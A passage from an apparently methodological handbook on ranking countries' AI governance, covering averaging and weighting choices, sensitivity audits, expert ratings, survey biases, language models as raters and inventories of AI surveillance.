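An arithmetic average is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one indicator makes up for a low score on another. A geometric average multiplies the scores instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents:

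Arithmetic = (w₁ × x₁) + (w₂ × x₂) + (w₃ × x₃)

Geometric = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃

The handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic average of 6, but their geometric averages are about 2.1 and 6. Geometric averaging suits cases where a weakness in one area undermines the others, as when a country has a strict law but nobody to enforce it. But a single zero reduces the whole score to zero.

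The choice of averaging method matters in the 27-country pilot on AI and democratic backsliding. Its makers score each country on economic inequality, the information environment, splits among elites, state capacity and polarisation, and take the simple mean. New Zealand ranks 10th that way but 19th with a geometric average, because its polarisation score is relatively weak. The makers also tried other methods of scaling, weighting and filling in missing data, and found the ranking almost always stable, with geometric averaging the exception.

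### The same two countries under different rules

Arden and Belmar, the invented countries with the station cameras, can show how these choices interact. Arden is closed and has many AI rules, while Belmar is open and has fewer. Arden scores 70 for AI policy, 10 for civil society and 40 for enabling conditions, and Belmar scores 50, 50 and 80.

| Method | Arden | Belmar | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
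| Index weights (60%, 10%, 30%) | 55 | 59 | Belmar |
| AI policy only | 70 | 50 | Arden |
| Equal weights | 40 | 60 | Belmar |
| Index weights, geometric average | 48.7 | 57.6 | Belmar |
| Index weights, two types of misuse on record in Belmar | 55 | 54.9 | Arden |

Arden leads Belmar by 20 points on policy and trails by 40 on each of the other pillars. If p is the weight on policy, Arden's overall lead is 20p − 40(1 − p), or 60p − 40. This is positive only when p is more than two thirds, however the team divides the remaining weight. The dispute between the two countries' supporters is therefore about how much weight written rules deserve, with Arden ahead at 70% and Belmar ahead at 60%.

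In the last row, Belmar loses 7% for two recorded types of government misuse, although Arden's lack of recorded misuse may only mean that nobody there was free to report it. With geometric averaging, Belmar would have kept its lead after the penalty, by 53.5 to 48.7.

### How stable the real ranking is

Adams and colleagues publish each country's pillar scores as well as its final score, so anyone can work out the size of the misuse penalty and, from that, how many types of misuse the researchers recorded.

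| Country | AI policy | Civil society | Enabling conditions | Types of misuse | Final score and rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 71.2 | 42.9 | 94.1 | 0 | 75.3 (1st) |
| Netherlands | 76.5 | 57.9 | 85.2 | 4 | 69.5 (5th) |
| United States | 51.1 | 48.1 | 73.0 | 2 | 53.3 (27th) |
| China | 50.9 | 33.3 | 48.5 | 4 | 43.6 (42nd) |
| Kosovo | 0 | 3.1 | 60.9 | 0 | 18.6 (103rd) |

The Netherlands is a real example of what happened to Belmar. Without the penalty it would have come first, with 77.2 points. The researchers recorded four types of misuse in both the Netherlands and China, the most for any country, so each loses 10%.

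The United States and China score almost the same on AI policy. The United States leads by 8.9 points before the penalty, but 7.3 of those points come from enabling conditions. On AI policy alone, the United States would rank 23rd and China 26th, so most of the 15-place gap between them in the full ranking has little to do with AI rules.

The index's statistical audit recalculated the ranking in 47 ways, using a tool from the Joint Research Centre:

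- Seven methods of scaling, each with three sets of weights (the index's own, equal and random) and two kinds of average, make 42 versions.
- Four versions combine countries' ranks on each indicator instead of their scores.
- One version compares countries in pairs, pillar by pillar.

The top and bottom of the table hardly moved. Norway came first and South Sudan last in every version used to calculate the published ranges. The middle was less stable, and about a third of countries shifted by more than ten places among the versions with linear scaling.

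China's published range runs from 40th to 72nd, the widest of any country, while the American range runs from 21st to 33rd. The two ranges do not overlap, so the American lead is fairly secure. The United States scores higher on all three pillars, though by only 0.2 points on AI policy, so no set of pillar weights could reverse the order. Reweighting the index's five themes could put China ahead, because China leads on trust and safety and on ethics and sustainability. The American lead is largest on AI in public services, at 62 points to 31.

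Some other comparisons are less reliable than they look from the ranks alone. Singapore's range (38th to 51st) overlaps with China's, so its two-place lead means little. South Africa is 35 places below China, but its range (48th to 79th) also overlaps with China's. Panama's range starts at 78th, so its place below China is more reliable.

The misuse penalty probably explains why China's range is so wide. One of the scaling methods sets the average country at 50 on every indicator, and most countries' totals end up close to that. A country with 55 is comfortably above average, but a 10% penalty lowers its score to 49.5, just below average. In a table of 135 countries, that would put it close to 72nd. The same penalty lowers a country's rank far less on the index's usual scale, where scores are more spread out. A seemingly technical choice of scaling method can therefore determine how much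 government misuse affects a country's rank.

The published ranges also leave out geometric averaging, which Adeleke and colleagues report disrupted the ranking most. The ranges come from 15 versions that use linear scaling and arithmetic averages, and they exclude each country's highest and lowest rank. Geometric averaging was disruptive, especially with equal weights, because many countries have zeros or very uneven scores. This happened even with a correction that adds 50 points to every pillar before multiplying and subtracts 50 afterwards.

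The team left those versions out because responsible AI is a young field, in which many countries have not yet done anything in several areas. That is a reasonable defence of the main ranking, but a weak one of the ranges, which are supposed to show how much the method matters. The team could easily have printed a second range that included the geometric versions.

The methodology calls the audit independent, although the person thanked in the index's report for its statistical review also co-wrote the methodology. A more basic limit is that this kind of audit varies the formula but not the evidence, so if researchers missed a surveillance system in a closed country, it is missing from all 47 versions.

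Individual indicators affect the ranking much less than the method does. When the audit removed them one at a time, removing the share of electricity from low-carbon sources had the largest effect, a total of 34 places moved across all countries.

Adams and colleagues concede that a government engaged in serious violations "may still score relatively well on other governance dimensions". This is almost inevitable because the penalty never exceeds 10%. Someone who thinks a nationwide system for tracking a minority should cancel out most of a government's other achievements needs a different rule, such as a cap on the final score.

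### Should democracy count towards the score?

The pilot on democratic backsliding uses 29 indicators about AI and 88 about the general health of a democracy. Authoritarian states score lower because of the second group. The makers included it on the grounds that AI becomes dangerous at a lower level of capability in such states. That claim came from a conversation with a researcher whose case studies were unpublished at the time. It is plausible, but a conversation is weak support for a rule that affects every score.

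The pilot's top ten countries are all liberal democracies. The design nearly guarantees this result, so it is not evidence that liberal democracies are safer from AI.

The case for counting democracy in a ranking is that a rule protects people only if somebody can enforce it against the government. The court in The Hague that halted SyRI relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, and Robert Williams sued Detroit under general civil rights law. Both cases depended on independent courts and neither needed a law about AI, so an index that counted only AI rules would have missed this protection. Free elections and a free press also offer protection, because journalists can expose a system and voters can remove the people who bought it.

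The main argument against counting enabling conditions in the score is that it makes the ranking circular. If democracies and autocracies had identical AI policies and civil society scores, but democracies averaged 70 on enabling conditions and autocracies 40, a 30% weight on those conditions would put democracies 9 points ahead. Someone who then cited the index to show that democracies govern AI better would be repeating an assumption its makers built into it. The effect in the Global Index on Responsible AI is smaller, because many of its enabling conditions concern things like cybersecurity and the price of phones, but it works the same way.

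A second objection is that a country can score points for AI governance without governing AI. Kosovo has no points for AI policy, yet it ranks above 32 other countries. About 98% of its score comes from enabling conditions, and the team estimated 7 of the 15 indicators for those conditions because the data were missing. Tajikistan, one place lower, has 10.6 points for AI policy.

Both arguments are partly right, and they differ partly over how to combine the scores. If an index counts courts because they make AI rules effective, it should multiply the score for rules by the score for courts. Arden's 70 points for policy, multiplied by 0.4 for its weak institutions, would become 28, and Belmar's 50, multiplied by 0.8, would become 40. A country without AI rules would score zero. The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI used national conditions as coefficients in a similar way,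 but the second edition adds them instead, which makes the scores easier to interpret.

Multiplication is flawed because it would give no credit for cases like SyRI, where a court protected people without an AI law. It is also as circular as addition if the purpose is to test whether regime type affects AI governance.

Whether a score should include democracy depends on what the score is for. It should count courts, the press and elections if people use it to choose where to deploy a sensitive system or to judge where people are least likely to be harmed by one, but it has to leave them out if the question is whether democracies make better AI rules. Readers use the same published number for both purposes, so it is better to report separate scores for AI rules, general checks on power and recorded conduct.

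Governments can quote separate scores selectively for political purposes. Chinese officials, for example, could advertise that their country is within 0.2 points of the United States on AI policy and omit the other two scores. But the statement would be true, and anyone could answer it by citing the omitted scores. Selective reading is harder to spot in a single total, because nobody can see which part of the score produced the result. The pilot's makers defend indices mainly as a way to raise public awareness, and a single number is useful for that. They could still publish one, as long as the separate scores appear beside it.

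Even a separate policy score can mislead in a test of regime type. Adams and colleagues counted 76 cases since the first edition in which countries' coverage became more enforceable, and the EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of them, spread over 21 member states. Those states are nearly all democracies, but they did not make their decisions separately. Treating them as 21 independent observations would greatly overstate how strongly democracy is associated with binding AI rules. Counting the EU once, or comparing only countries outside it, would avoid the problem.

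### Indices inside indices

Regime type can also enter a score several times when one index includes others. The mapping of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues has a clear example. To check that their sample covered a wide range of countries, they scored each one on six equally weighted clusters. The cluster for democracy and AI governance infrastructure averages up to seven measures:

- whether the country has a body such as an AI safety institute
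- whether it has a general AI law
- CAIDP's index of AI and democratic values
- the International Monetary Fund's index of preparedness for AI
- Transparency International's index of perceived corruption
- the Oxford Insights readiness ranking
- the pilot on AI and democratic backsliding

CAIDP's index and the pilot both give higher scores to countries with democratic institutions, so regime type counts at least twice. The corruption index probably adds to this, since countries with independent courts tend to score better on it. AI policy also counts more than once, directly through the general AI law and again through CAIDP's metrics. The pilot covers only 27 countries, so the averages for other countries don't include it.

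The readiness and preparedness measures, by contrast, can favor wealthy autocracies because they reward state capacity. The United Arab Emirates, a monarchy without competitive elections for its rulers, scores 5.08 out of 10 on this cluster, and Brazil scores 4.84. A reader who judged by the cluster's name could wrongly conclude that the Emirates is more democratic than Brazil.

The nesting does little harm in Schwab and colleagues' study because each nested index makes up only about 2% to 3% of the composite, and they use the composite to describe their sample, not to judge anyone's governance. They also say the composite predicts very little about the AI rules the sampled jurisdictions produce. The nesting would be a serious problem if someone used the cluster to compare the AI governance of democracies and autocracies.

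It is often hard to see when one index draws on another. The Global Index on Responsible AI uses both V-Dem's measures and the World Bank's rule-of-law indicator. The World Bank builds that indicator from other organisations' ratings, which have included V-Dem's, so the same experts' opinions can be counted twice in the final score.

Overlapping measures can be useful. If two teams independently survey different experts about a country's courts, averaging their results reduces error. But when both measures rest on the same survey, including the second gives that survey more weight without adding information. A ranking's makers can avoid this by tracing every borrowed index to its original sources and counting each source once, which is tedious but simple.

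### Ranking without fixed weights

Some teams let readers choose the weights. Stanford's ranking of national AI strength has an online tool for this. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) warns that countries in the middle and lower tiers are often so close together that slight changes in the weights can significantly affect their ranks. The team also gives less weight to indicators with poor coverage, because some sources cover certain types of country better than others. Adjustable weights are useful for exploring, but they also let a government publish the combination that makes it look best.

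Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, proposed replacing fixed weights with probabilities. They used the Global AI Index from the British news company Tortoise Media, which ranks 62 countries on seven criteria. It mostly measures AI capacity, and government strategy has a weight of only 4%. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw a random set of weights, calculate the ranking, and repeat this many times.
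2. Record how often each country lands in each position, and how often it beats each other country.
3. Place one country above another if it wins in more than half of the draws.

The United States stayed first and China second under this method, so their positions depend little on Tortoise's weights. The United Kingdom fell from 4th to 7th, while Germany rose from 8th to 5th. Across the full rankings, roughly three in ten pairs of countries changed order. Moving just one percentage point of the original weighting from the operating environment to infrastructure made Canada and South Korea swap places.

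The team also looked for criteria that overlap. Research scores correlated at about 0.85 with both development and commercial venture scores, so a weighted sum partly counts the same strength several times. Research also had the largest weight, 26%. Campello and colleagues corrected for the overlap with a formula that discounts correlated criteria. With random weights, the better of their two versions of the formula changed the ranking very little.

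Random weights are not neutral, because drawing them all from the same range makes each criterion equally important on average. Government strategy then counts as much as research. Campello and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores expert opinion and the quality of the data, so they also tried a version that keeps Tortoise's order of importance for the criteria but lets the exact weights vary. In that version the United Kingdom returned to 4th place.

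The two versions give different degrees of confidence that Belmar is ahead of Arden. If every way of dividing the weight among the three pillars is equally likely, Belmar wins in eight out of nine draws. If policy must weigh most and civil society least, as in the real index, Belmar wins in only two out of three. It is more honest to report that Belmar is probably ahead, unless written rules count for more than two thirds of the weight, than to report a score of 59 to 55. Arden's supporters would have to argue that written rules deserve that much weight.

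The handbook also describes the "benefit of the doubt" approach, which could help with complaints about bias. It scores each country with the weights most favourable to that country, usually within limits so that no criterion drops out entirely. A government that still ranks low can't blame the weights and has to say which indicators it thinks are wrong.

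## Ratings by experts and answers from the public

A government that ranks low even under the weights most favourable to it will probably dispute the indicators based on people's judgement. The Global Index on Responsible AI uses V-Dem's expert ratings, and the AGILE Index counts survey answers about trust in AI. Both rely on people picking a point on a scale, and two people can use the same scale differently. For example, one expert may call a court "fairly independent" while another calls the same court "hardly independent".

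### When the same answer means different things

A survey question has measurement invariance if people in the same situation give the same answer on average in every country. Without it, a gap between two countries' averages may reflect only differences in how people answer. Some comparisons remain valid when invariance partly fails. If everyone in Arden adds a point to every answer, a researcher can still find out whether older people there trust the police more than younger people do, but cannot compare Arden's average with Belmar's.

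King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, cite an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Kerala has the highest literacy and life expectancy in India, but its people report by far the most illness. People in Bihar, where schools and clinics are poor, report some of the least. Americans report even more illness than people in Kerala. A health ministry that relied on these answers alone would send too many doctors to Kerala and too few to Bihar.

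King and colleagues' remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an invented person. Respondents rate this person on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in these ratings show how each respondent uses the scale.

For example, a survey might ask people in Arden and Belmar how much say they have over what the police do with their photo, from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal). It would also ask them to rate, on the same scale, how much say two invented people have. Dana cannot find out whether the police hold her photo, and no office will take her complaint. Omar found out that the police held his photo and complained, and an independent official had it deleted.

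| | Respondent in Arden | Respondent in Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of own say | 3 | 2 |
| Rating of Dana | 3 | 1 |
| Rating of Omar | 5 | 3 |
| Corrected position | 2 (level with Dana) | 3 (between Dana and Omar) |

The corrected position runs from 1 (below Dana) to 5 (above Omar). The respondent in Arden reported more say than the other respondent but has less when each one's answer is compared with their own ratings of Dana and Omar.

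In survey data analyzed by King and colleagues, Chinese respondents reported more say in government than Mexicans did, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for seven decades. Correcting for differences in how respondents used the rating scale reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of an invented man who cannot vote and suffers in silence.

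The vignette method assumes that everyone understands the invented cases in the same way, and that people rate themselves on the scale the same way they rate the invented people. The second assumption is doubtful where people fear the authorities, because they can safely report that an invented person has no say, but perhaps not that they have none themselves. Vignettes can correct for differences in how people use a scale, but not for answers changed by fear.

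### How V-Dem turns opinions into scores

V-Dem's experts face the same problem, since most of them know only one country well. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, describe how the project deals with it:

1. V-Dem looks for at least five experts per question and country. Normally at least three of them are nationals or permanent residents, and V-Dem turns away people with close ties to parties or senior officials. It keeps their names secret.
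2. Each expert answers narrow questions, such as how violent an election was, by choosing among worded options. They also state how confident they are.
3. About 12% of the experts also rate other countries, which V-Dem calls bridge coding. Many rate anchoring vignettes as well.
4. A statistical model estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is, and combines the ratings into one estimate with a margin of error.
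5. Fixed formulas combine the estimates into indices.

Suppose an expert on Arden gives its press freedom a 3 and, as a bridge coder, gives Belmar's a 4. Belmar's own experts give it a 3. The Arden expert seems to be about a point more generous than they are, so the estimate for Arden should come down. V-Dem's model makes adjustments like this for all experts at once, and gives less weight to experts whose ratings often move in the opposite direction from their colleagues'.

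The Electoral Democracy Index averages two numbers, a weighted average of five component scores and the product of those scores. A country where all adults can vote and all officials are elected scores 1 on both of those components. If it scores 0.2 on each of the other three (clean elections, free association and free expression), its weighted average is 0.40 and its product is 0.008. Its index score is then 0.20, so formal voting rights make up for only a little of the repression.

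Coppedge and colleagues acknowledge that bridge coding alone does not make countries fully comparable, so they also use other statistical techniques to reduce the problem. They tested which personal characteristics predict an expert's ratings and found that only country of origin did so consistently, with domestic experts rating more harshly than foreign ones. V-Dem relaxes its rule on domestic experts where it cannot find independent ones or where taking part would endanger them, so repressive countries are likely to have more foreign raters. If the model did not fully correct for this, those countries' ratings would be too favorable, the opposite of the bias their governments usually allege.

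V-Dem added a survey on digital society in 2019. It includes how far a government filters the internet, shuts it down, spreads false information or monitors political posts on social media, and whether the law protects users' data. It is the closest V-Dem comes to AI governance, but its designers had social media in mind. Monitoring is also usually secret, so experts have to infer it from leaks, arrests and court cases. They rely more on the government's reputation where there are few of these.

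### Less democracy or stricter raters

An expert's standards can also change over time. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) noted that most evidence of a global decline in democracy comes from expert ratings. They checked this evidence against indicators that need little judgement, such as whether the ruling party lost the last election.

Measures that don't rely on expert judgment show little sign of democratic decline. Ruling parties lose elections about as often as they did in the late 1990s, and the winners' share of the vote has, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who reached a term limit tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail has risen since the early 2000s, but killings of journalists have fallen since about 2008. An index averaging several such measures kept rising slowly after 2000 while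 the expert ratings dipped. Weighting countries by population produces a recent decline, but that decline depends heavily on India and China.

Little and Meng offer two explanations. Leaders may now undermine democracy in subtler ways that such indicators miss, or experts, who read far more news about backsliding than they used to, may judge the same conduct more harshly. V-Dem's model would not correct for harsher judgements because it assumes that each expert's standards stay constant. Little and Meng think expert bias explains at least part of the gap, but they do not rule out a decline that only expert judgement can detect.

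Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, replied for V-Dem that narrow questions with answer options described in words limit the effect of general pessimism. They tested whether the experts had grown more pessimistic and found no evidence of it. They concede that if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time, the model probably could not adjust. Since 2020, V-Dem has therefore asked new experts to rate selected years back to 1900, to give them a longer frame of reference.

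Their other objection is that Little and Meng measure something else. Among countries scoring at least 0.4 on the Electoral Democracy Index, the two indices correlate at only 0.16. Elected leaders who take control of courts and broadcasters do not need to ban the opposition, so an indicator of banned parties will miss them. In 2025, for example, V-Dem recorded a steep fall for the United States, but the country held no nationwide election that year and kept its constitutional term limits, so most of Little and Meng's indicators would hardly have moved. A measure of democracy can cover whether Congress still restrains the president in practice only by relying on judgement.

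Other contributions reach conclusions somewhere in between. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) used observable facts to predict the scores of three well-known indices. Two of its four authors also work on V-Dem. The predicted scores show backsliding, but it starts later and is weaker than in some of the original indices, with at most a modest fall in the average level of democracy. Freedom House's scores fit the observable facts particularly poorly in recent years. The organisation responds in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that it rates civil liberties as well as elections.

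Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues looked for bias in 19 rounds of expert ratings of American democracy (*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, 2024). Experts who had coded for V-Dem, or who were outspoken about American democracy on Twitter, were no more pessimistic than the rest. This is only partly reassuring, because a change that affected all experts equally would not show up in a comparison between them.

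The two sides have since moved closer. Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, wrote that everyone in the debate agrees that backsliding is happening in at least some countries. They also commented on the design of *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025), a study by Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues of pessimism among V-Dem's experts. The philosopher Sharon Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, argues that the dispute calls for a clearer idea of what "objective" means, and distinguishes three aspects of objectivity.

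When comparing AI governance, the dispute matters most for claims about change. If all experts have become a little stricter, the ranking of countries in a given year should hardly be affected, but estimates of how much the world or one country has declined become less reliable. The ranking would also be less reliable if experts had become stricter about only some countries, such as those that dominate the news.

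Human rights monitoring seems to have changed in a similar way, but there the change hid an improvement. Scores based on the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department had shown little progress for decades. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss argued that monitors now look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as torture, so a police force that behaved exactly as it did in 1980 would get a worse report today. He combined these scores with records of mass killings and similar events, assumed that the standard for recording those had stayed the same, and used a statistical model to estimate how far the monitors' standard had moved. With that correction, respect for human rights had improved since about 1980.

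David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the improvement came mostly from the records of killings. Killings had become rarer, and the model treated this as evidence that torture and political imprisonment had too. Fariss defended his result the following year. The objection is serious because a government can switch from killing its critics to jailing them, as the figures on journalists suggest. But it does not affect Fariss's point about standards. Anyone comparing reports on police surveillance from 2010 and 2026 has to consider that monitors barely looked for facial recognition in 2010.

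### Language models as raters

Some index makers already use language models, which can rate every country within a few hours using the same instructions. For *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, models proposed scores and experts reviewed them. This approach may reduce the problem of differing experts, but according to the index's methodology, models may be biased in how they evaluate different jurisdictions.

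Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, asked two models 54 V-Dem questions about 171 countries in 2023. On average, GPT-4o's answers correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.64 and Llama-3.1's at 0.50. GPT-4o rated about 80% of countries as less democratic than the experts did, by 0.28 points on average across all countries. Llama-3.1 rated 97% of them as more democratic, by an average of 0.5 points. These gaps are fairly large because most of the questions have four or five answer options.

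Both models almost matched the experts on countries where the experts agree, which are mostly rich democracies. The typical spread among experts is about 0.25 points for Denmark and 1.25 for Rwanda, and the models' errors grew with that spread. The choice of model therefore hardly affects Denmark's score but could change Rwanda's a lot. Averaging the two models reduced the gap to about 0.1 points, but only because their errors happened to be in opposite directions. An analyst cannot know whether that is the case without expert ratings to check against.

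Newer models have not clearly done better. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the test on 53 of the questions. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost commercial model, reached a correlation of 0.63, the same as their recalculated result for GPT-4o. The best model, a commercial system called JEV that returns probabilities instead of text, reached 0.68. V-Dem had published its 2023 ratings before the developers trained these newer models, so the models may have partly memorized the answers. All of them did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year. If a model mostly repeats a country's reputation, its ratings would lag when a democracy declines or an autocracy opens up.

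In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), Chupilkin ran a close variant of the reversal test on four models. Each model scored two dull policies from 0 to 100, one for a shared customs platform and one for reporting cyber incidents. Only the name of the foreign power supporting the policy changed between versions of the text.

| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
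| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek, number only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, with a short explanation | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

DeepSeek, the only Chinese model of the four, treated the powers alike until Chupilkin asked it to explain its scores. Asking a model for reasons can therefore change its answers, so an audit should test models with and without that request. The experiment had only ten runs for each combination of policy and supporter, but most of the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

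These gaps are not necessarily double standards. Chupilkin accepts that a supporter's identity can matter, for instance if joining a cyber-reporting platform means sharing sensitive data with the supporting country. That would explain Claude Sonnet's scores, which fell mainly on the cyber policy. It is a weaker explanation for Gemini, which rated the customs platform 27.5 points lower when China supported it.

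Other experiments found a similar tendency. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements. Agreement fell in all four, including DeepSeek's, when a statement was attributed to a Chinese person. In one test in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026), all four models, including Alibaba's Qwen, treated China less favourably than an unbiased reference on six of eight topics, and Britain more favourably on at least six. Prompts can also reverse the bias. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), models told to answer as a Chinese patriot preferred China's account of historical disputes almost every time.

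Models can also be too lenient when they apply the law. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) compared ten models with legal experts on whether 120 sample excerpts complied with the EU's AI Act. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median score on all but seven excerpts. o3-mini gave a higher score than the experts on 54% of the excerpts and a lower one on less than 2%. If an index team used such a model for some countries and lawyers for others, the countries that the model rated would have an advantage.

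An analyst who wants a model to rate laws can test it by submitting each text several times under different country names and reporting how much the scores change. Weidmann and Maerz suggest a more limited role for models. V-Dem's experts don't record the facts behind their ratings, so a model could collect referenced evidence for each question, which the experts would check before giving their ratings. People would still make the judgements, and outsiders could look up the evidence.

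### What people say about AI

Public opinion differs from expert ratings because it comes from the people who live with the technology. Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel surveyed more than 6,000 internet users in four countries for *Between Security and Convenience* (2021). In China, 67% strongly or somewhat accepted facial recognition, compared with 50% in the United Kingdom, 48% in the United States and 38% in Germany. In all four countries, people associated facial recognition more with convenience and security than with surveillance.

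The gap in general trust in AI is wider. In a November 2025 poll by the public relations firm Edelman, 87% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, against 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in the United Kingdom and 32% in the United States. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study and found that 57% in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, against 39% in advanced ones. Brazil is a democracy, so wealth or recent growth may explain part of the difference between China and the West. Comparing China with the United States alone cannot separate these effects from that of regime type.

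In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI well. In India 89% did, compared with 44% in the United States. These figures don't measure how well either country regulates AI. Americans might have less confidence because US rules are weaker, or because they hear more about the rules' failures.

### Answers that are safe to give

In some countries, people may also hide what they think. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments, which let people answer without revealing their view on any single item. Half the respondents see, say, three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with a sensitive statement added, such as one supporting the Communist Party. If the first group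 agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 60% of people must agree with the sensitive statement.

Over 90% of respondents said they supported the party when asked directly, but estimates from the list experiments were between 50% and 70%. Carter and colleagues regard these estimates as an upper limit, since some people may not trust the list either. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found a gap of about 25 percentage points with the same method in 2019.

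But list experiments can produce figures that are too low even if nobody is hiding anything. Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter found this in Russia in *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (2023). Their lists put Vladimir Putin's support 10 to 20 points below ordinary polls, but placebo lists, which test the method, suggested that much of the gap was artificial. They concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls indicated. Part of the Chinese gap of 20 to 40 points could have the same cause, so the 50% to 70% range is a rough estimate, but the gap is large enough that some of it is probably real.

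Support for the party is a more sensitive topic than AI, and Chinese respondents do criticise some uses of AI. In the Beijing survey that Diya cites, for example, a large majority opposed facial recognition in commercial areas. Answers about shops and apps are therefore probably more candid than answers about police databases, and analysts should not apply the party-support gap to every question about AI.

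People can also answer sincerely without knowing much about a system. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao, 2022) examines support for government schemes that rate or blacklist people and companies. In an experiment with 750 college students, support fell significantly among those who read about how the state could use the systems for repression, but did not rise among those who read about how the systems maintain social order. In a national survey, people who had learned of the systems from state media were more supportive. Censorship can therefore produce genuine approval, and a list experiment would not detect the problem.

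### What approval is evidence of

High approval is still useful evidence. If most people in a city say that face payment saves them time, an analyst who describes them only as victims leaves out a benefit they report. Approval also helps explain why a government can expand a system without much resistance.

A national survey cannot show that a system treats everyone fairly. A surveillance programme may severely affect a small minority, while the survey mostly records the views of people the programme leaves alone. This applies to Detroit as well as Xinjiang. In a 2022 Pew Research Center report, 46% of American adults thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad. Those figures have no bearing on whether Detroit's police wronged Robert Williams by arresting him over a false match.

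The AGILE Index counts public optimism as a sign of good AI governance in a small part of its score, which is even harder to defend. Kerala's residents probably reported more illness than Bihar's because they knew more about their health, and a public that hears about wrongful arrests and biased software will likewise report less trust. Trust would be better evidence if it rose after a government fixed a known problem, because people would then be responding to the government's actions.

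Chinese officials and some scholars object that Western analysts take public approval at face value at home but explain it away in China. An analyst who does this only because China is an autocracy is applying a double standard. Analysts who discount approval need a rule that would work in any country, such as giving it less weight where people could be punished for their answers or cannot find out how the system works.

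Under that rule, Chinese answers about the police and the party lose most of their weight, while answers about shopping apps keep much of theirs. The rule also applies to democracies. In May 2006 USA Today reported that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and a Washington Post-ABC News poll that month found that a majority considered the programme acceptable. But the government did not confirm the programme until Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013, so respondents had few ways to find out how it worked, and their approval counts for less. Criticism that might get a respondent into trouble is stronger evidence than praise that could not, so the opposition to cameras in Beijing's commercial areas deserves more weight than China's approval figures.

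## Inventories of surveillance systems and records of AI harm

When Americans told pollsters in 2006 that they found the bulk collection of phone records acceptable, few facts about it were public. Researchers who count surveillance systems or AI harms also lack facts. They depend on what governments publish, what journalists uncover, and what they can find and read, so a country's total reflects its openness as well as its conduct.

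### Which governments have the tools

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published the best-known inventory, the AI Global Surveillance Index, in 2019 and updated it in 2022. He used open sources, which Business Recorder described in 2019 as public records and media reports, and put them in a public online library.

| | 2019 edition | 2022 edition |
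|---|---|---|
| Countries with AI surveillance | 75 of 176 | 97 of 179 |
| Facial recognition in public places | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing, such as crime prediction | 52 | 69 |
| "Smart city" or "safe city" sensor networks | 56 | 64 |
| Social media surveillance | Not reported | 38 |

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) found AI surveillance systems in 51% of liberal democracies, 41% of electoral democracies, 41% of electoral autocracies and 37% of closed autocracies. The later edition, *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022), found them in 97 countries, 52 of which are democracies. V-Dem classed 89 of 179 countries as democracies for that year, so about 58% of democracies and 50% of autocracies had such systems.

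These figures don't show that democracies spy on their citizens more than dictatorships do, though people sometimes cite them as evidence of that. Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, the web page for the 2019 edition, cautions that the index does not separate legitimate from unlawful uses, and that many uses fall into a "murky middle ground". The index also counts each technology once per country, whatever the scale. China's system in Xinjiang, which combines facial recognition with social media monitoring to control a whole region, gets the same mark for facial recognition as a trial in a single city elsewhere. Liberal democracies are also mostly rich, so they can afford more equipment than a poor autocracy can.

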